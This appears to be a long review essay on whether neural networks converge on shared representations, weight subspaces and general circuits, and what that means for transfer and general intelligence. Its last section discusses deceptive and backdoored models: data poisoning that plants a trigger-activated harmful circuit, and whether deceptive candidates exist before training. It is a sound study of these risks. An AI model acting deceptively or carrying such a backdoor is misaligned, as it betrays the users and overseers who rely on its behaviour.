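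But agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, a picture and its caption would share fewer than two. Chance would give about 0.01 in a set of 1,024 items, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because the models also differed in their design, training objectives and data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences may make models more alike, and that special-purpose systems might not converge. A better test would be to train identical networks on different numbers of tasks and compare networks that had no training task in common.

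Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence, but it doesn't rely on eliminating solutions. It concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. In an idealised world, the similarity that such a network assigns to two events $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If waves appear in 1 per cent of all scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes near a beach, the logarithm of the ratio is $\log 20$, or about 3. When every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text therefore learn the same similarities. Each network has only one training task, so the match comes from the shared statistics of their data. Real captions don't meet this condition, because they leave out much of what is in the picture.

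### What remains after correcting the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values $d$ in the representation of each item. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares two models' similarities across all pairs of items. For unrelated representations of $n$ items, the expected CKA score is roughly proportional to $d/n$ instead of zero, so wider models look more alike.

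The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Suppose that one in a thousand unrelated pairs of layers reaches a certain score by chance, and that the pairs are independent. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs and a 13 per cent chance of at least one such match. With 48 layers each, they have 2,304 pairs and a 90 per cent chance.

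Gröger and colleagues correct for both by randomly reassigning the captions to the pictures many times and finding the best match each time. They take the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of these shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. Better models therefore seem to agree more about which items are close together, but not about how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

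Even when models agree about neighbours, they may agree only about broad groups and not about finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the score between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of items if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but remains stable if that number grows in proportion. In a small set, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be other dogs. In a very large set, they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, which a caption might not mention. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns more generally that a rise in one similarity score doesn't show convergence in every aspect of a representation.

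Other critics object to the claim that networks are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. If a unit responds to horses and also to cows in poor light, we can't tell from its activity alone whether it represents horses or either animal. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but points out that the underlying reality in Huh and colleagues' argument is a probability distribution over events. Such a distribution is not a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. These objections matter less for the transfer claim, because shared similarities could help with a new task whatever they represent.

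### One small region of weights

Networks with similar representations need not have similar weights. The closest test of Numendil's proposal is by Kaushik and colleagues (December 2025, revised October 2026). They look for a shared subspace in five steps.

1. Take the same layer from many networks of one design and stack its weights.
2. Subtract an average.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the stacked weights vary most.
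4. Keep the fewest directions that explain a chosen share of the variation.
5. Rebuild each network from these directions and measure its performance.

The rebuilt weights of network $m$ are

$$\hat w_m=\mu+\sum_{j=1}^{r}c_{mj}\,u_j$$

where all the networks share the average $\mu$ and the $r$ directions $u_j$, and only the coefficients $c_{mj}$ are the network's own. In one test, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five vision transformers that they had not used to find the directions. With 16 directions per layer, average accuracy fell only from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent.

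Many of these networks were not trained independently, which makes this less surprising. The table shows the origin of the main groups.

| Models | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One base model |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | Fine-tuned from one base model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Public repository, unfiltered |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Public repository, unfiltered |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Trained from scratch |
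| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Trained from scratch |

At least 550 of the models, more than 40 per cent of the total, therefore started from one of two bases. Kaushik and colleagues say the vision transformers had different initialisations. But the repository, Hugging Face, contains many fine-tuned copies of a few popular networks, so many of the vision transformers and GPT-2 models probably share a base too. The groups that include models trained from scratch together contain only 49 models, under 4 per cent of the total.

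A shared base network can make networks look alike even after the average is subtracted. In the simplest version of the method, the average is a single number for each feature, taken over all the networks and all the weights for that feature, so subtracting it leaves much of the base network in the stacked weights. For example, five hundred identical copies of a layer would produce the same directions as one copy.

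The Mistral result avoids this problem because an adapter contains only a change to the base network, stored as two small matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. But all 500 adapters modify the same network, so they may share directions that are useful only in that network. Different pairs of matrices can also store the same change, and Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis describes the stored matrices rather than the changes themselves. As a control, they rebuilt adapters from the discarded directions. These adapters worked much worse, but the control is weak because the discarded directions are by definition those that explain the least variation.

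The nine ResNet-50 classifiers are a better test because each started from random weights. Their training data ranged from photographs of faces to medical scans. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of them, each time using only directions computed from the other eight. The original networks had an average accuracy of 81.0 per cent. The rebuilt ones averaged 56.7 per cent when the directions explained 60 per cent of the variation, 77.9 per cent when they explained 80 per cent, and 80.4 per cent when they explained 90 per cent.

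However, these directions describe only the shapes of small kernels. A kernel is the grid of weights connecting one channel of a layer to a channel of the next. In a ResNet-50, most kernels larger than $1\times1$ have $3\times3=9$ weights, so the "subspace" for these kernels can have at most nine dimensions. The $1\times1$ kernels have only one weight each, so one direction covers them all.

The kernels have something in common. If their nine weights were independent random numbers, eight directions would be needed to explain 80 per cent of the variation. By comparison, the rebuilt networks at this setting have fewer than two coefficients per kernel, or about 2.1 million for roughly 1.26 million $3\times3$ kernels. But those coefficients can differ between networks, and they determine how strongly each channel affects the next. Two networks could therefore use the same kernel shapes and have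 no path in common.

The test on 3D shape generators used whole weight matrices from 20 networks, each of which had learned a different shape. Rebuilding the networks increased the average distance between the generated points and the true shape from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between networks. This suggests some shared structure, but the tasks were all of the same kind.

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) aligned networks with one another and compared their weights. In several layers of VGG-type image classifiers, the weights of networks trained on different collections of natural images had much the same principal directions. Guth and Ménard suggest this explains transfer between such collections, but the result doesn't extend to dissimilar kinds of data.

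Kaushik and colleagues also prove a theorem about how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. They point out that the theorem doesn't show that a small shared subspace exists.

### The same computation in different places

Independently trained networks can perform the same computation using quite different directions in their internal activity. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for directions along which a network's activity varies a lot and strongly affects its answers. A small set of these directions is a core if the network can still perform the task when only they remain, and its performance falls to about chance when they are removed.

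Schiffman trained three small transformers from different random weights to predict the same four-state Markov chain. Each used 64 values at every position, but a three-dimensional core was enough for the task. The cores overlapped by 0.02 to 0.04, where 1 means identical. Two random three-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about $3/64$, or 0.05, on the usual definition. But after a change of coordinates, the information in the cores matched almost perfectly, and each core reproduced the dynamics of the Markov chain.

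This is evidence against a literal reading of Numendil's proposal, since even networks trained on the same task did not use the same directions. It is compatible with the results for ResNet-50, because rearranging a network's channels doesn't change the shapes of its kernels.

Schiffman also found similar cores in six language models from four families, with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. In each, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. In one model given "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is expected, because any model that gets verbs right must distinguish singular from plural, but part of it remained after Schiffman controlled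 for whether the nouns were singular or plural.

A task with several steps gives stronger evidence. To complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model must detect that John's name is repeated and predict "Mary". Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence, and fitted a linear rule that predicts how changing the first core affects the second. A rule fitted to the same model explained 77 per cent of the effect on average, and a rule transferred from another model explained 60 per cent. The transferred rule explained none of the effect when the alignment between the models was shuffled.

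These results show that different networks can learn the same computation for the same task. But all six models learned to predict text, so the results don't show whether networks trained on different tasks become alike.

Schiffman's most direct evidence against the removal claim comes from modular addition. Three transformers learned to add modulo 53, and a compact core formed when they grokked. When Schiffman extended training from 2,000 to 20,000 epochs with weight decay still on, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. About the same number of dimensions were enough for the task, but many more had to be removed to reduce the network to chance. The network had accumulated redundant versions of the same computation, using almost all of the 26 possible frequencies. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the core stayed compact.

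Weight decay can favour copies because it penalises the squares of the weights. Suppose a network adds the outputs of several equally good circuits, and each circuit's penalty is the square of its strength. One circuit of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, two of strength $1/2$ have a total penalty of $1/2$, and 26 of strength $1/26$ have a total penalty of $1/26$. As in the competition between memorising and general circuits, the result depends on how strength relates to the weights. If each strength were the product of two equal weights, the total penalty would be the same however many circuits shared the work.

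Weight decay can therefore remove an inefficient memorising circuit and then multiply the general circuit that replaces it. Longer training did not leave fewer working paths, as it should have if training mainly removed them. Redundancy also seemed to help the networks generalise. The delay before grokking was shorter for larger moduli, which allow more frequencies, and networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also provides more pairs of numbers to learn from, so the number of frequencies may not be the only cause.

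## From transfer to general intelligence

Suppose training does leave a network with paths that help on other tasks. The generality claim is that this is evidence of general intelligence, or a route to it. Whether that follows depends on what one means by general intelligence.

### Competence and learning efficiency

In one sense, a system is generally intelligent if it does well at many different tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued for another definition, under which intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Designers can make a system good at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so Chollet counts both against it. Leaving out some weights and averages, the contribution of each task is

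$$\frac{GD}{P+E}$$

where $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty (how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised), $P$ is the relevant knowledge it began with and $E$ is the relevant experience it has had since.

Transfer by pruning could increase competence while reducing learning efficiency. Suppose that an untrained network needs 10,000 examples to learn any task. After long training, it has paths that handle 90 per cent of new tasks with no further examples, but it has also lost plasticity, as Dohare and colleagues' networks did, and needs 20,000 examples for each of the other tasks. The average number of examples per task falls fivefold, from 10,000 to 2,000, even though the network learns half as efficiently as before when no existing path works. Chollet's measure would also include the examples used in the long training.

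### More candidates and returns to scale

One argument for the generality claim is that a larger network contains more subnetworks, so it has more chances of containing a good one. Kokotajlo asked whether the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests the scaling hypothesis, by which he meant that many architectures besides the transformer would get substantially better as they get bigger. If such gains continued indefinitely, engineers could reach general competence by building larger networks.

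Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, answered that it depends on how the quality of candidates is distributed. As more candidates are added, the best one improves very slowly if the distribution is short-tailed, because exceptional candidates are so rare, but keeps getting much better if it is long-tailed. The table shows the quality level that only about one candidate in the whole set exceeds. The short-tailed case is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and in the long-tailed case the chance that a candidate's quality exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$.

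| Number of candidates | Best candidate, short tail | Best candidate, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 32,000 |

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review post, cites a comment by a user called dsj that makes the short-tailed case look better. The number of subnetworks grows exponentially with the size of the network, since $n$ weights allow $2^n$ masks. If the subnetworks were independent draws from the bell curve, the best would score about $1.2\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of weights would double the best score. But they are far from independent. Two subnetworks that differ in one weight out of a million will usually be about equally good, so there are far fewer separate chances than $2^n$.

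The same post points out that engineers usually build larger networks for harder tasks, which may need larger tickets. If a ticket works only when each of its $k$ weights has the right one of two settings, finding it takes about $2^k$ independent tries. A ticket of 20 weights takes about a million tries, and one of 40 takes about a trillion. Adding more candidates therefore keeps helping only if the smallest useful ticket grows slowly as tasks get harder.

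A larger supply of good candidate subnetworks also helps only if training finds them. The lottery ticket conjecture is that training does find them, but this is untested. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* concludes that the evidence for the conjecture is insufficient. The evidence would be much stronger if rewinding a trained network and searching for a mask over the untrained one both picked out almost the same subnetwork.

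Scaling can also work without selection. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark studied networks that learn the function $y=x^2$. An earlier theory predicted that the error would fall as $N^{-4}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, but they found that it fell as $N^{-1}$, so doubling the network halved the error instead of dividing it by 16. They suggest that wider networks contain more lottery tickets and combine them. This fits the measured rate, because averaging $k$ estimates with independent errors of the same size divides the mean squared error by $k$. If they are right, the larger network improves by keeping many mediocre candidates, and suppressing all but one of them would make it worse.

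### Intelligence as a search over programs

In *May 2021 News* (2021), the pseudonymous writer Gwern speculates that intelligence consists of running small programs, with a preference for simple ones, and that the best way to find them is to search a smooth loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights). In an essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, Gwern describes a large network as an ensemble of many subnetworks and argues that a learner trained on many tasks needs fewer examples to learn the next one.

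This theory gives a reason why transfer and intelligence might be related. A short program usually covers many cases. For example, a table of sums modulo 113 needs 12,769 entries and is useless for anything else, while a rule for adding angles gives all the same sums and could be part of other calculations. If training favours short programs, it should also favour programs that can be reused in other tasks.

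But a search over programs doesn't require them to exist beforehand. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern restates the theory as applying enough computation to a search for programs, where the best solution is a relatively long one. A particular 1,000-bit program has a $2^{-1000}$ chance of appearing in 1,000 random bits, so a search that finds such programs must build them from parts that are useful on their own. The networks of Michaud and colleagues did this when they assembled a large parity from small ones. So Gwern could be right about intelligence even if the candidates and removal claims are false.

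### Whether a sparser network would need less data

Numendil instead concluded from transfer that a sparser and far more efficient architecture exists inside today's language models. Children learn to speak without terabytes of text, so some efficient learner must be possible. Numendil also thought this learner must be simple, because the human genome has little room for complex mental priors and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, seems fairly uniform.

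A commenter called zoop objected that this conflates two kinds of efficiency, using few weights to store what a network has learned and learning from few examples. It isn't obvious that a network with the first ability has the second.

The parity network that Merrill and colleagues trained shows that a network can reach a compact solution without learning it efficiently from examples. It ended up needing fewer than ten of its units. The rule is even more compact, because there are only 9,880 ways to choose 3 relevant bits from 40, and specifying one takes less than 14 bits of information. In principle, 20 examples would almost certainly identify the right choice, since each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. The network had 1,000 examples and still memorised them before it found the rule. The spare units may even have helped it learn, since Edelman and colleagues found that wider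 networks can learn parities from fewer examples.

Comparisons between brains and language models also suggest that efficient learners could be larger. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives a very loose estimate of 100 trillion weights for the human brain and about 0.1 trillion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Larger models also generally reduce their loss more per example than smaller ones. Gwern therefore proposes training networks far larger than today's, using high learning rates and small, varied datasets. These networks would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, but would then generalise much as people do. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely". It is almost the opposite of Numendil's proposal, though both start from the observation that people need less data, so that observation doesn't settle which architecture would explain it.

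### What sparsity costs

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformer language models on Python code, keeping them sparse from the beginning by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

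The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had only 12 nodes and 9 connections. On these tasks, the circuits alone worked almost as well as the full model, and deleting them from the model severely harmed its performance.

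Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which achieve this separation, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation in training and in use as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the extra computation comes from units that stop working during training and from the difficulty of running sparse models efficiently. The researchers expect to reduce this part, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones.

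At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made a model worse at predicting code. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. A sparse network apparently needs many possible positions for its few connections. One explanation that Gao and colleagues discuss is that ordinary networks store many overlapping concepts in the same units, and so approximate a much larger sparse network. If that is right, the sparse architecture underlying a language model would be larger than the model itself.

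These results don't rule out Numendil's architecture. Gao and colleagues wanted circuits that people could understand and did not test whether their models learned new tasks from less data. A better method of training sparse networks might remove much of the inefficiency.

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits shows that a compact, separate path need not be a general one. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. As this predicts, the model made mistakes on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues could also cause errors by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

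### Reasoning in unfamiliar programming languages

A model that has learned general reasoning paths in training should be able to apply a familiar algorithm in an unfamiliar notation. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on two programming languages that rarely appear in training data. One, usually abbreviated to BF, has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells. In the other, Befunge, the program is a grid and execution can move through it in any direction. The prompts included the full rules of each language and worked examples.

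The tasks were easy in ordinary languages, but average accuracy was only about 12 per cent in BF and 29 per cent in Befunge. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the models. The results for printing two-letter words are from tests with ten worked examples.

| Model | BF, printing | BF, sorting five items | BF, copying | Befunge, printing | Befunge, Fibonacci numbers | Befunge, factorials |
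|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 65 | 1 | 95 | 93 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is too closely tied to the knowledge they learned alongside it. They suggest that o1 did best in BF because of its extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. But o1 did not have this advantage in Befunge, so the benefit of that training was uneven.

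Some of the failures may have nothing to do with reasoning. To print the letter K in BF, a program has to raise a memory cell to 75, the letter's code, and one counting error ruins the result. Sorting on a row of cells also requires a different procedure from sorting in Python, so a model may be able to do one but not the other. Han and colleagues report no scores for people who had read the same instructions. The results are good evidence that these models had no path for sorting that worked in every notation, but they don't show how much better a general reasoner would have done, or what current models can do.

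As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose separating reasoning from knowledge. They would train a model from scratch by rewarding correct solutions, starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols so that it can find answers by trial and error. The model would work on a small amount of text at a time and keep its knowledge in an external memory. They base this partly on Zhong and Andreas's result that random transformers can do simple algorithmic tasks, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that some meaningful circuits exist before training. They expect rewards to develop these into circuits that transfer better. This is a version of the candidates claim in which training improves the candidates as well as selecting them.

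Han and colleagues tested parts of the proposal on a small scale. On a 9×9 Go board, they matched a program trained only by rewards against one that first imitated strong human players. The second program then trained by rewards too, but with a penalty for moving away from what it had learned by imitation. The rewards-only program won 66 per cent of the games, and 92 per cent when the penalty was stronger. The penalty seems to cause much of the difference, and Han and colleagues accept that without it both programs could eventually play equally well.

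In the second test, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights picked out vectors at right angles to a given one. It scored 89 per cent on unseen problems before any extra training, 93 per cent after reinforcement learning, and 80 per cent when it was trained to imitate example answers before reinforcement learning. All these versions had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't test the central proposal, which is to replace ordinary pretraining.

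Han and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate knowledge from reasoning completely, and that artificial tasks might not transfer to language. The second worry is serious because the benefit of brackets and automata disappeared quickly when Stern and colleagues added more text.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor called $g$, and researchers have found a similar pattern in language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found that the scores of 591 models on 12 tests correlated positively and fitted a general factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that three factors fitted the scores of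 29 models on 27 tasks better than one. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

A common factor describes differences between models, which can have several causes, so it does not by itself show that each model uses a few general circuits for many tests. A defender of the generality claim could still say that we should expect a common factor if models did work this way.

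- **Scale.** Models with more training tend to be better at everything. Suppose that two abilities share no circuits, but each correlates at 0.9 with the amount of training. If nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at $0.9\times0.9=0.81$.
- **Overlapping parts.** Suppose that 1,000 small circuits vary in quality independently from model to model, and that each test score is the sum of a random half of them. Two tests then have about 250 of their 500 circuits in common, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. With 12 tests, most likely no circuit contributes to all of them.
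- **Mutual support.** Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) explained human $g$ by supposing that separate abilities help one another to develop. Reading, for example, makes it easier to learn history.

*May 2021 News* offers an explanation of human $g$ based on the brain's total supply of resources for learning and coordinating specialised skills. The equivalent in a network might be its size or its training. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general factor scores, though with diminishing returns.

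Comparing models of the same size that had the same amount and kind of training would remove much of the effect of scale. If scores on different tests still correlated across these models, shared circuits would be a better explanation than scale. Confirming it would require deleting the circuits that a single model uses for one test and measuring how much its scores on the others fell.

### Tests on new tasks

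Benchmarks of existing skills mainly measure competence. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, comes closer to measuring learning efficiency. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the environments.

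A high score on a test of this kind counts against the view that language models cannot handle new tasks. It also bears on a question from Hastings, a commenter on Numendil's post, who distinguished slow learning by gradient descent, which takes billions of examples, from the fast learning a model does within a prompt. Hastings asked whether fast learning works only on tasks represented in the training data. If a model succeeds in environments unlike anything in its training, its fast learning must extend beyond those tasks. But it is hard to establish how closely the training resembled the test.

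A high score still doesn't fully establish intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his measure also includes the experience a system needed beforehand. A model that trains on trillions of words and then learns a new game in a few moves is efficient within the game, but not when its earlier training is counted.

The score also doesn't show how the model succeeds. The model could be using general circuits that survived from its random starting weights, a learning procedure it acquired during pretraining, or strategies it learned through reinforcement learning on other games. All three would lead to a high score, so distinguishing them would require experiments on the model's internals.

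### Whether harmful circuits could exist from the start

The candidates claim would also have consequences for safety. A comment below *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* says the main safety question is whether training selects a model or constructs one. If training selects from all possible programs, the options include deceptive programs from the start, meaning ones that behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. Biological evolution, by contrast, took a long time to build anything that acted like an agent.

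Demski made this into an argument, which *parsing abram on gradations of inner alignment obstacles* summarises. It has roughly four steps.

1. An attacker can poison training data so that a network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but harmfully when it sees a trigger.
2. If training only selects among existing circuits, the harmful circuit must have existed before training.
3. On ordinary data, this circuit does as well as a harmless one.
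4. Ordinary training therefore has no reason to suppress it.

Some safety plans assume that an untrained network is harmless and try to stop training from making it deceptive. If Demski's argument is right, that assumption is false and these plans fail. Demski devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure that the conclusion was silly.

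The best reply, which concerns the second step, is that a subnetwork that can be trained into a harmful one wasn't necessarily harmful beforehand. Filan pointed out to Kokotajlo that the original winning tickets perform badly until they are trained. Some random networks do contain a subnetwork that works without training, but *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes Wentworth's objection that a dog-detecting subnetwork works only once the rest of the network is disconnected. Until then, its units don't respond to dogs in particular, so there is no reason to expect gradient descent to strengthen them for that purpose. The same should apply to a circuit for deception, which is probably much more complicated than one for recognising dogs.

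The poisoned data could also supply the harmful behaviour. A 40-bit trigger has about a trillion possible values, and an attacker can choose any of them. It is much more plausible that training builds a response to the chosen trigger than that the network began with a separate circuit for every possible one.

Wentworth's tangent-space version is harder to dismiss, because its candidates are all the functions that a suitable change to the weights would produce. As Kokotajlo summarised the worry, training discards the candidates that don't fit the data and picks one of the rest at random, and deceptive candidates that fit may outnumber well-behaved ones. A commenter on the summary of Demski's argument replied that even a rock contains deceptive agents in this sense, since one could interpret its parts as carrying out almost any computation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because gradient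 descent can turn a network into one of its candidates but can't do the same to a rock. But the worry depends on how many candidates of each kind there are, and nobody has counted them. It also assumes a random choice, whereas the neural race and the work on weight decay suggest that training favours circuits that learn quickly or need small weights.

Demski's conclusion is more plausible for a model that has finished pretraining. Such a model contains abilities that already work, and Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning can stop a network from using an ability without removing it. If pretraining has built a harmful ability, later training could bring it out, as may have happened in the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code. Developers would have a chance to notice the ability as it formed, or to leave out the data that produced it, but not if it came with the random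 starting weights.
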